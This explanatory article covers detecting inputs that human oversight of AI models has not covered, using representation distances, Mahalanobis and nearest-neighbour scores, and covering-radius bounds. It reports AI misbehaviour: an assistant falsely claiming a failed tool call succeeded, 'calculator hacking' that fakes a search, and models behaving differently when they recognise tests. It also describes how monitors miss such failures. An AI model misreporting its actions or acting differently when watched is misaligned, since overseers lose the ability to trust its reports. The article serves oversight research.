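# Using a model's own measure of similarity to find inputs that human oversight has not covered

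## The problem: inputs unlike anything a person has checked

Human oversight of a large AI model works by sampling. Evaluators judge the model's responses to test prompts before release and read some user conversations afterward. The inputs people have examined, together with the model's responses, make up the checked set. People never read most deployment inputs, which are the inputs the model receives in real use. Many of these closely resemble cases in the checked set, but others resemble none of them, and the evaluators' work gives little reason for confidence in how the model handles those. One way to look for such inputs is to use the model itself to compute how similar two inputs are, then send reviewers the inputs that are far from every checked case. This approach borrows from anomaly detection, the statistical search for observations that differ from a reference set.

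A user asks an assistant for a playlist called "Gym Beats" and names three songs. The assistant calls a tool (a piece of outside software) that creates playlists, giving it the right title and songs, but the tool returns an error. The assistant then tells the user that the playlist is ready. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes this conversation in MOOD, a benchmark of failures that a model's developers did not foresee.

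Suppose evaluators had checked several hundred of this assistant's tool calls. Every call had worked, and the assistant had correctly reported success each time. The evaluators could not tell from these cases whether the assistant was honest or would report success whatever the tool returned.

### Why most inputs go unchecked

The most obvious reason some inputs go unchecked is that there are too many of them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to review millions of ChatGPT conversations in many languages. A person spending one minute on each would need more than eight working years to review one million. The cases are also getting longer, because developers increasingly deploy models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI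 Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended. They also find that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

More testing before release helps only up to a point, because the prompts that evaluators write by hand can be narrow or unrepresentative, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Developers therefore also check samples of real conversations. Choosing those samples has become a research problem. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

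Developers hand much of the remaining work to other models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists layers that run from probes on a model's activations, through model-based reviewers, to a human response. This widens coverage a great deal, but the models that do the checking have the same problem. A guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, also learned from a finite set of labelled examples, and people may never have tested how it labels a strange conversation.

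### When checking one input supports trust in another

Programmers who test ordinary software have a partial answer to this. If a payroll program applies one formula to every salary below 50,000, a few tests in that range are good evidence about the rest, since the same lines of code handle all of them. Other lines may handle a salary of 60,000, and the earlier tests give no information about those. A neural network has no such lines to inspect, because every input passes through the same layers of arithmetic and only the pattern of numbers inside varies. If two inputs produce nearly the same pattern, the model will respond to them in nearly the same way, so an evaluator's verdict on one is evidence about the other. That verdict may not apply to an input with a very different pattern, because the model may be using different learned behaviour.

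Similarity in the raw text is a poor substitute for similarity inside the model. In the playlist conversation, the error message differs from a success message by only a few words in a long exchange, but those words reverse the correct reply. Translating the whole exchange into Swahili changes almost every word but not the correct reply. The same problem occurs with images. Brightening a photograph of a road sign changes nearly every pixel but nothing that matters to a driver, while turning the 3 of a 30 limit into an 8 changes very few pixels but raises the limit to 80. Feng and colleagues looked at two surface measures of their conversations, length and school-grade reading level. The failures overlapped heavily with the training data on both, so neither measure can be used to identify the failures.

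However, similarity computed from the model can miss important differences, because training preserves the distinctions that matter for the training task and can collapse others. Feng and colleagues believe this is why many of their failure cases had guard-model activations close to those of ordinary training conversations. A model whose training never depended on whether a tool call worked might compute almost the same numbers for a success and an error. Treating the error like a success would place the failed call near hundreds of approved cases and also lead the assistant to give the wrong reply.

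Checking the model on one input therefore justifies trusting it on another only if the model handles both the same way and that handling is right for both. A similarity score is evidence only about whether the model handles them the same way. Whether that handling is right depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a playlist exists. A large distance is a good reason to have a person review the input, but a small distance does not show that the model handled it correctly.

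### Representations, gradients, kernels and error rates

A representation is the list of numbers, called activations, that a layer of the model computes for an input. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but a toy layer that produces two might give (2, 1) for a request to create a playlist and (1, 2) for a request to delete one.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the model's output would change relative to a small change in that parameter. If a model has one parameter *w* and outputs *w* times *x*, its gradient at *x* = 3 is 3, because raising *w* by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03.

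A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of any two inputs and behaves like an inner product. An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. For example, the toy representations (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) score 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

Researchers have developed three kinds of similarity measure based on the model itself. Representation distance measures how far a new input's activations are from those of each reference case, or from their centre. Gradient kernels take the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, which measures how much a small training step on one would change the output on the other. Influence scores estimate how the model's behaviour on one example would change if another example had more or less weight in training.

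The main alternative is density-based detectors, which fit a probability distribution to reference data and flag inputs that have low probability under it. These overlap with methods based on representation distance. For example, the popular Mahalanobis distance scales an input's distance from the centre of a reference set by how much the set varies in each direction, and it ranks inputs exactly as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density fitted to that set would.

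An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different source or kind of situation than a reference set. Any claim that an input is OOD must name the reference set. A Swahili conversation is OOD relative to an English test set but may be ordinary relative to the multilingual text a model was first trained on.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. At 1%, a service with a million acceptable conversations a day would send 10,000 of them to reviewers. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The tool-call failure is the kind of case a distance score is meant to catch, but current scores mostly miss it. Feng and colleagues collected 1,458 conversations in which an assistant invents a tool or reports success after an error. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary safe conversations, their best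 method on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, had a recall of 2.7%, or about 39 conversations. No method had a recall above 5.3% on any of the six models in their main comparison.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. A detector that orders 90 of 100 such pairs correctly has an AUROC of about 0.9. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal cases higher. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when few false positives are allowed. If every failure scores above 95% of normal cases but below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

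### Four questions that need separate answers

Much confusion about these detectors comes from treating four questions as one: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether it is unlike the checked set, whether the model is unsure of its response, and whether the response is wrong.

Whether the failed playlist call is unlike the training data depends on which data one means. Error messages are common in the general text that language models first train on, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their test cases are foreign to it. But they deliberately excluded this kind of deception from the smaller set they used to train their monitors. The call is certainly unlike the checked set if evaluators saw only calls that worked. The assistant's reply is false and expresses no doubt.

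Doubt is the hardest of the four to detect from outside the model. A common stand-in is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues found that very few tokens (the word fragments that models process) in conversations of this type had high perplexity, so averaging over the whole conversation diluted the signal. Each part of such a conversation is ordinary, including the error message and the cheerful confirmation, and only their combination is odd. The perplexity came from a separate model that the researchers had tuned on safe conversations, so it is at best indirect evidence of the assistant's uncertainty.

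An input can also be unfamiliar but harmless. MOOD contains 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, which are unlike the training set and would be unlike any checked set in English. The responses are still acceptable, but one of the detectors flagged nearly all of the conversations. Any method that looks for unfamiliar inputs will find many cases of this benign novelty.

Conversely, an assistant can confidently give a wrong answer to a familiar kind of question. Sheahan describes a user who had felt a strong earthquake and asked an assistant for its epicentre. Relying on out-of-date sources, the assistant gave the place and magnitude of a different earthquake. The user challenged the answer several times, and each time the assistant repeated it. Evaluators may well have checked plenty of questions about recent events, in which case a distance score would probably not have flagged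 this one. The fault lay in the sources and in the assistant's failure to express doubt.

Training data and the checked set can each contain kinds of input that the other lacks. Tool errors are common on the web but may be missing from an evaluation, and an attack that a tester invents after training has ended can be in the checked set but not in the training data. Most published detectors measure distance from training data. Feng and colleagues, for instance, fitted theirs to conversations from their training set that a judge model, and no person, had scored as safe. Their results show how well a detector can find inputs unlike those conversations. It might not do as well with human-checked cases as the reference, since a checked set is usually far smaller and people choose its contents for other reasons.

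### Two ways oversight can be weak

Sometimes nobody has checked anything similar to the input a model receives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what seems to be such a case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. In principle, measuring distance from the checked set could help find such inputs, because a new kind of situation should lie far from the old test cases if the model represents them differently.

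In other cases, someone has looked but could not judge. Sheahan describes a user whose request for an Excel macro to delete certain data could have meant clearing some cells or removing entire rows. The assistant supplied code that removed the rows, with no confirmation step or backup. The user discovered the mistake only after running the macro and losing the data. A reviewer who had read the reply beforehand could easily have approved it. OpenAI's AI judges also identified some faults that users in the conversation apparently could not perceive. Such faults are common in code. One MOOD example correctly deletes a repair record from a database, but it pastes text from the web address straight into the database command, which lets an attacker rewrite the command. A reviewer without security training would probably approve it.

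Measuring distance from checked inputs can make this second weakness worse. Once the mistaken approval of the macro enters the checked set, the next request for a similar macro looks well covered because it is close to an approved case. Ten more approvals by equally hurried reviewers would make it look even better covered. The distance score can help only if each entry in the checked set also records how reliable the judgement was, for example whether the reviewer ran the code or whether a second reviewer agreed. The system could then measure distance from the reliable entries alone, so the next macro would count as unchecked and go to someone willing to test it on a copy of the spreadsheet.

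## Deciding what counts as checked

Before computing any distance, a developer has to decide what an entry in the checked set contains and which cases qualify. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing on a specific input. An entry therefore needs the input, the response and a verdict, along with details of the judging. An entry for the failed playlist call might look like this:

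| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The whole conversation up to the reply, including the tool's error message |
| Response | The claim that the playlist is ready, and the model version that made it |
| Verdict | Unacceptable |
| Judge | One contractor, no second opinion |
| Aids | The tool's log and a written rule on reporting errors |
| Confidence | 95% |

The model version matters because the verdict applies to a response, not a prompt. A new version may answer the same prompt differently, and the old approval is then no evidence about the new answer.

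The written rule matters because people disagree about what counts as bad behaviour. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, notes that people struggle to agree even on a definition of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Schwettmann's organisation, Transluce, builds a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric for experts to correct. OpenAI collected rubrics from the public and found that the scores depended on whom it asked, which prompts it used and how it combined the answers.

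Rejected cases belong in the checked set too, but the system should measure distance from them separately, because an input needs less attention when it is close to an approved case and more when it is close to a known failure.

### Training data, benchmarks and reviewed cases

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant to convert a drug dose for a premature baby. The model trained on many web pages about dosing, so the question is close to its training data. A medical benchmark might cover only adult doses, so the question is some way from the benchmark's prompts. If the hospital's reviewers have read only conversations about appointments, the question is very far from anything they have checked.

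The meaning of an input's distance depends on the reference set. An input far from the training data may be beyond what the model has learned to do. The model's benchmark score is a poor guide to its performance on inputs far from the benchmark's prompts. Only distance from the reviewed cases bears directly on oversight. Benchmark prompts do not count as checked cases until someone has judged this model's responses to them.

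### Coverage as a distance

The covering radius of a checked set is the largest distance from any input to its nearest checked case. Suppose inputs lie along a line, with checked cases at 0 and 10 and unchecked inputs at 1, 4, 9 and 16. The unchecked inputs are 1, 4, 1 and 6 away from their nearest checked cases, so the covering radius is 6. Checking the input at 16 would reduce the radius to 4, while checking only the input at 1 would leave it at 6.

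Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this radius to bound a model's error. They wanted to know which images people should label when they cannot afford to label all of them, and they looked for a core-set, a small subset that trains a classifier almost as well as the whole collection would. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on the labelled images. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, its average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) over all *n* images is at most

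δ(λ₁ + λ₂*LC*) + √(*L*² log(1/γ) / 2*n*)

Here δ is the covering radius, *L* is the largest possible loss and *C* is the number of classes. The smoothness constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the true label probabilities can change as the image changes. With δ = 0.05, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5, *L* = 1 and two classes, the first term is 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.1. With 50,000 images and γ = 0.05, the second term adds about 0.005. The number of labelled images does not appear in the formula, so labelling another image helps only if it shrinks the radius.

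Sener and Savarese proved this for a classifier trained on the labelled images. Developers do not normally train a language model on its checked set, so the theorem does not apply directly to oversight, but a simpler argument does. Suppose the probability of bad behaviour is zero at an approved case and changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Then it is at most λδ for any input within δ of that case. With λ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 10%.

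Both arguments depend on smoothness, the assumption most likely to fail for large models. Suppose the model places the success and error versions of the playlist call 0.01 apart but reports success for both. Then λ must be at least 100, so the limit λδ is at least 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Sener and Savarese's proof that the loss is smooth covers only convolutional networks, an older design for images, and a loss function they did not use in their experiments. Their smoothness constant also grows with every layer. If each layer can double a difference, 16 layers can multiply it by 65,536. Large language models use a different design and usually have more layers. The proof also uses distances between the images themselves, whereas the experiments used distances between activations in the network's last fully connected layer.

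The theorem's other assumptions are also doubtful. Sener and Savarese concede that zero error on the labelled images is not entirely realistic. For a checked set, the equivalent assumption is that every approval is correct. They also assume that all the images come independently from one fixed distribution, but people keep finding new uses for a deployed model, and attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried. The theorem limits only the average loss, so the response to a rare input could still be disastrous.

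Some evidence suggests that models respond similarly to similar inputs in simple settings. Thee Ho, in a mentorship project under the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, asked language models whether they would say certain statements about their personality and opinions. Ho then predicted each answer from the stored answers to the most similar statements. The predictions correlated strongly with the real answers, and the correlation fell by only about 0.2 when Ho ignored all statements with a similarity above 0.8. When Ho put "Hitler mode" before each question, the average similarity to the nearest ordinary question fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, and the stored answers predicted most models' new answers poorly.

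These similarities came from a separate embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. The tested models' own earliest activations gave worse predictions on ordinary questions, but they worked well on the "Hitler mode" questions once Ho had stored answers to other questions of that type. The drop in similarity was therefore a useful warning, and storing examples of the new situation largely fixed the problem. These were short yes-or-no questions, though, and Ho did not test cases where one tool result reverses the right answer.

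### Choosing the next cases to check

Reviewers can also use the covering radius to choose what to check next. They check the input farthest from its nearest checked case, add it to the checked set and repeat. In the example on the line, they would check the input at 16 and then the one at 4, which brings the radius down to 1. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but this greedy rule never leaves a radius more than twice the best one.

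Sener and Savarese refined the greedy selection and tested it on three image classification tasks, where it beat every alternative they tried. One alternative used the true labels to favour images on which the classifier did worst, but it did worse than choosing at random, apparently because its picks clustered together and left large regions uncovered. Their method had less of an advantage on the task with 100 classes, which is consistent with the *C* in their formula.

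A drawback of selecting the farthest inputs for oversight is that they include corrupted files and random keystrokes. Sener and Savarese allow their method to leave up to one image in 10,000 uncovered, and *In Defense of Core-set* (2022) proposes a selection rule that also considers density. Both changes make sense for training a classifier, but an overseer may need to see a strange, isolated input. A quick filter for gibberish seems safer than a rule that ignores isolated points.

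Reviewers also cannot estimate the overall failure rate directly from cases chosen this way. Suppose 1% of conversations are far from the checked set, and reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the rest. They find ten failures among the distant conversations and one among the others. The raw rate is 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.22%.

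### How test prompts differ from real use

A checked set made of test prompts may be far from real use, however many prompts it contains. Evaluators write many of these prompts to provoke failures, and others look like exams. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an experiment in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py.

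Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, and researchers disagree about whether they behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, so test results can make a model look safer than it is. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations of agents than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to test results.

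Reading the transcripts may not reveal the problem either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that a model may act on such awareness without mentioning it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can also mistake a test for real use and still behave differently after release, because the test left out something important about the real setting.

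If a model can recognize when it is being tested, this could distort a distance score in two ways. If the model represents tests and real conversations differently, all real use may look far from the checked set. If the chosen measure ignores that difference, approvals given in tests will seem to cover real conversations where the model behaves differently.

By late 2026 developers were drawing more of their evaluations from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers simulated deployment, fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. To simulate a deployment, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

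The simulations also gave useful forecasts. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

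Tools are especially hard to simulate because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools used by OpenAI's coding agents. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated continuations, and at first it labeled the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, among other aids. Realistic tool errors matter for cases like the playlist call. A reader commented on the online version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such errors seem to make models suspect a test in both real and simulated use.

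Simulated deployment brings test inputs closer to real use, but a GPT-5 model graded the replies, so the method does not by itself produce human-checked cases. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT sample also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so a checked set built from it would contain none of these. OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Choosing distant conversations for the simulation might help find some rarer failures, but the choice is limited to kinds of conversation that have already happened.

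*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests that researchers outside the company can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when based on recent private data.

### Why hard cases look distant

People can judge easy cases quickly and confidently, so easy cases tend to fill the checked set. Reviewers of a tax assistant might approve hundreds of returns with a single employer and almost none with income from four countries. The model probably represents the complicated returns differently because they are longer and involve other rules. Even the correct ones would then look far from the checked set, and the score would mostly measure difficulty. Researchers have recreated this problem by training "quirky"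 models to answer wrongly in certain contexts, then giving detectors only easy trusted cases.

One remedy is to add hard cases whose answers are already known. An evaluator can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the model to find them from the product, or use a complicated tax return that the authorities have audited. Artificial problems may look like tests, so audited returns and other real cases are better where they exist. Another remedy is to compare each input only with checked cases of similar difficulty. An unusual tax return involving four countries then stands out from other four-country returns, but only if experts have checked enough of them.

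### Wrong verdicts in the checked set

A reference set can contain many kinds of bad entry besides the mistaken approval of the spreadsheet macro. Ho examined yes-or-no questions that a language model had written to test other models' attitudes to safety. Some entries were blank templates with a note to insert a question. Another, meant to test whether a model would accept correction, was a request for the sum of 2 and 2. A verdict on one of these would provide no information about safety but would still count as coverage.

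Repeating the judgement can help, but the rule for combining the verdicts matters. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes automated judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. Russell's team then had the judge examine each case several times and flagged the case only if it failed every time. They also changed some of the judge models and softened the rubrics. Together these changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a set of artificial, egregious failures.

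A checked set needs the opposite rule, under which a response passes only if every run approves it, because the most dangerous error here is a false approval. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of bad responses and examines each one three times, with independent errors. Then 27% of bad responses pass if one approval is enough (1 − 0.9³), but only 0.1% pass if all three runs must approve (0.1³). Requiring all three approvals also rejects more good responses, which then need another look. The errors of one model run three times are unlikely to be independent, so adding a second judge with different aids helps more than another run.

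A developer can also weight each approval by the reviewer's reliability, which can be measured by mixing known failures into the review queue and counting how many the reviewer misses. An approval from a reviewer who misses 30% of them should provide less coverage than one from a reviewer who misses 2%. This can be formalized by treating unreliable verdicts as noisy measurements.

It is usually better to keep a doubtful entry, stop counting it as coverage and have someone judge it again. Removing it is the simplest remedy, but doubtful entries are often hard ones, so removal can make the difficulty gap worse. Ho suggests passing user feedback on to the nearest stored inputs. One complaint about deleted spreadsheet rows could then prompt reviewers to recheck every similar approval.

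### What the automated judge has seen

When a model supplies the verdicts, its own training limits what it can judge reliably. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested this early on with a reward model, which scores how well a response fits human preferences. They gave it pairs of English summaries and measured how often it chose the one that people preferred. They then translated the texts to be summarised, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

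| Text to be summarised | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so translating the summaries removed more than a quarter of the judge's advantage over chance. Translating only the source texts reduced it much less. A detector that checks only the user's prompt could therefore miss the cases where the judge is least accurate.

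LeVine and colleagues also replaced, added or deleted random words in the responses. When they changed a moderate share of the words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the text was close to nonsense. So a judge's stated confidence is least trustworthy on responses that are somewhat unfamiliar, which are much harder to spot than nonsense.

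The reward model in this experiment is old, and current judges are far more capable. But the low recall of guard models on the unforeseen failures from Feng and colleagues suggests that the underlying problem remains. Each automatically judged entry therefore needs two distances. The first is computed from the model under oversight and measures how far the input is from the human-checked cases. The second is computed from the judge and measures how far the whole conversation, including the response, is from the judge's training data.

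Developers who use someone else's judge may be unable to measure the second distance, because the training data for many reward models is not public. LeVine and colleagues instead used a score computed only from the reward model's outputs. Its AUROC was 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated source texts, which is too low to rely on the score alone when deciding which verdicts to trust. Developers who trained the judge themselves can measure the distance directly and send a person the cases that are far from its training data.

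## Measuring distance between internal representations

A developer can use the same procedure to measure distance in the model under oversight and in its judge:

1. Run every case in the checked set through the model.
2. Store the activations at one or more layers.
3. Reduce the activations of all the tokens in a case to one list of numbers, or keep them separate.
4. Rescale the numbers so that none dominates just because its values are large.
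5. Repeat these steps for each new input and compute its distance from the checked cases.

Most evidence on these steps comes from detectors that measure distance from training data. *LPDS* (2026) is a rare exception, because its reference set contains a model's responses to variations of a reasoning problem that the model had already answered correctly.

### Which activations to store

The activations of the model under oversight show whether it handles two inputs alike. A guard model's activations show only whether the guard does, but they may still be better at exposing failures. Feng and colleagues added a Mahalanobis distance to their Gemma 2 9B guard model's own score, taking the activations either from the guard or from the base model they had trained it from. At a 1% false positive rate, they measured average recall over eight test sets, seven with unforeseen failures and one with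 unsafe conversations like those in the training data:

| Tokens used | Base model | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Largest value of each number | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| Last token only | 39.4% | 44.8% |

The guard had a recall of 38.8% without using any distance, so only the last combination helped much. Feng and colleagues give two reasons for the last token's advantage in the guard. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole conversation. The guard also learned to make its safe-or-unsafe decision from the last token. The second reason seems to matter more, since the last token gave no advantage in the base model. Both models read finished conversations, so the experiment does not show how well an assistant's own activations would work.

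Averaging gives every token equal weight, so a 20-token error message in a 600-token playlist conversation would make up only a thirtieth of the average. Taking the largest value of each number across all tokens preserves a brief spike, but it combines values from different tokens into a list that no single token produced.

The choice of layer also matters, because early layers are closer to the words of the input and late layers to the model's output. Many detectors use a layer near the end. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for example, averages the second-to-last layer of a guard model over all tokens. It then takes the smaller of the distances to known safe and known unsafe inputs, so an input close to a known failure counts as familiar. That makes sense for detecting novelty, but an overseer also needs the two distances separately.

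Different failures are easiest to detect at different layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) compared three kinds of attack in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, stood out most in the first few layers. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, stood out most in the middle layers. Backdoors are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and a trigger later sets off. The best layer for detecting them was usually late, but it ranged from layer 3 to layer 45 depending on the model and the attack.

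A developer who has examples of a model's mistakes can search for the layers that best expose them. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) chose a separate combination of layers for each class of image. Their system raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. But the layers that expose known mistakes may not expose a failure that nobody has foreseen.

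### Distance from the centre of the checked set

Mahalanobis distance compares a new input's representation *z* with the average of the checked cases, *μ*:

*d*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies across the checked cases and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference from the average by that number's standard deviation and then takes the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the result.

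Suppose the centre is (0, 0) and the two numbers have variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 3 / 2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. Euclidean distance ranks them the other way round, at 3 and 1.5. This rescaling is useful if the first number reflects the topic of a conversation and the second reflects whether a tool worked. The checked cases cover many topics, so a failed tool call is more unusual than a new topic.

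*Trust The Typical* (2026) compares Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and finds that Mahalanobis distance separates the two groups far better. However, the representations came from separate embedding models, so they do not show how the model under oversight handles the texts.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from a small checked set. A layer with 4,096 numbers has a matrix of about 16.8 million entries. If there are fewer checked cases than numbers, the cases do not vary at all in some directions, and the matrix has no inverse. A developer can ignore the correlations and use only the variances, add a small constant to every variance, or shrink the matrix towards a simpler one. Another option is to keep only the directions in which the checked cases vary most. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, combines this with shrinkage.

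Dropping the low-variance directions can remove the signal an overseer needs, such as the number that reflects whether a tool worked. Min and colleagues report that the most telling anomalies in their language models appeared in numbers that normally vary little. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite for an image classifier, where unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variation and the remaining directions mostly added noise.

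Ren and colleagues reduced this noise by subtracting a second distance. They divided the reference data into classes and computed a relative Mahalanobis distance for each class *k*:

RMD*ₖ*(*z*) = MD*ₖ*(*z*) − MD₀(*z*)

Here MD*ₖ* is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of class *k*, using a covariance matrix that all the classes share. MD₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the data, using a covariance matrix computed without class labels. The final score is the smallest RMD*ₖ*.

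Suppose an unfamiliar input has a squared distance of 104 from its nearest class, of which 100 comes from directions that do not distinguish the classes. A familiar input has a squared distance of 111, of which 110 comes from such directions. The plain distance wrongly ranks the familiar input as more unusual. If their background distances are 101 and 113, subtracting these gives relative distances of 3 and −2, which correctly rank the unfamiliar input as more unusual.

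Ren and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to detect customer requests that fell outside a system's intended uses. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.755 for the plain distance. After they trained BERT further on the task, both distances reached about 0.98. The plain distance was also less stable. As a network that classified bacteria by their DNA became more accurate during training, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the relative distance's improved.

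The classes in a checked set could be types of task. With only one class, the two distances are identical, so the relative distance is always zero. A developer could instead compute the background distance from a large sample of real conversations. The score would then be highest for inputs that are common in use but far from anything people have checked.

Another variant removes differences in the length of the representation vectors. The length, or norm, of a vector *z* is ‖*z*‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, apply this step to every representation before estimating the averages and the covariance:

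*ẑ* = *z* / ‖*z*‖

"Mahalanobis++" found that vector lengths in many image models varied much more than a Gaussian distribution would predict. Long vectors tended to receive high anomaly scores and short vectors low ones, whether or not the image was familiar. A plain black image, for example, can produce a short vector and therefore look normal. In one model, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. Normalising the vectors improved detection consistently across 44 models, and with the best of them 18.4% of unfamiliar images passed. These were all image models, so a developer should compare detection with and without normalisation before adopting it for a language model's activations.

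### Distance from individual checked cases

A single centre poorly summarises a checked set that contains several separate groups. Suppose a hospital's reviewers have checked only appointment requests, which form a tight cluster at (−5, 0), and billing questions, which form an equally large and tight cluster at (5, 0). The average of the checked cases is (0, 0), so a new input there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though the nearest checked case is about 5 units away. A checked case in the middle of either cluster has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1, so the unchecked input looks more typical by this measure than the cases people have examined.

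Using a separate centre for each group would solve this problem if the developer knew the groups. Nearest-neighbour distance does not require them:

*rₖ*(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍*ₖ*₎‖

Here *z*₍*ₖ*₎ is the *k*-th closest reference case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) normalises the vectors first and compares each new image with the training set. For a checked set, *k* = 1 gives the distance to the nearest checked case, which also defines the covering radius. A larger *k* protects against mistaken approvals, but with *k* = 5 a single entry cannot make an input look covered even if it is correct. Nearest-neighbour distance also ignores how much each number in the vectors normally varies, so dividing by the standard deviations before searching can help.

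Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity cos(*a*, *b*) is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so both measures give the same nearest neighbours.

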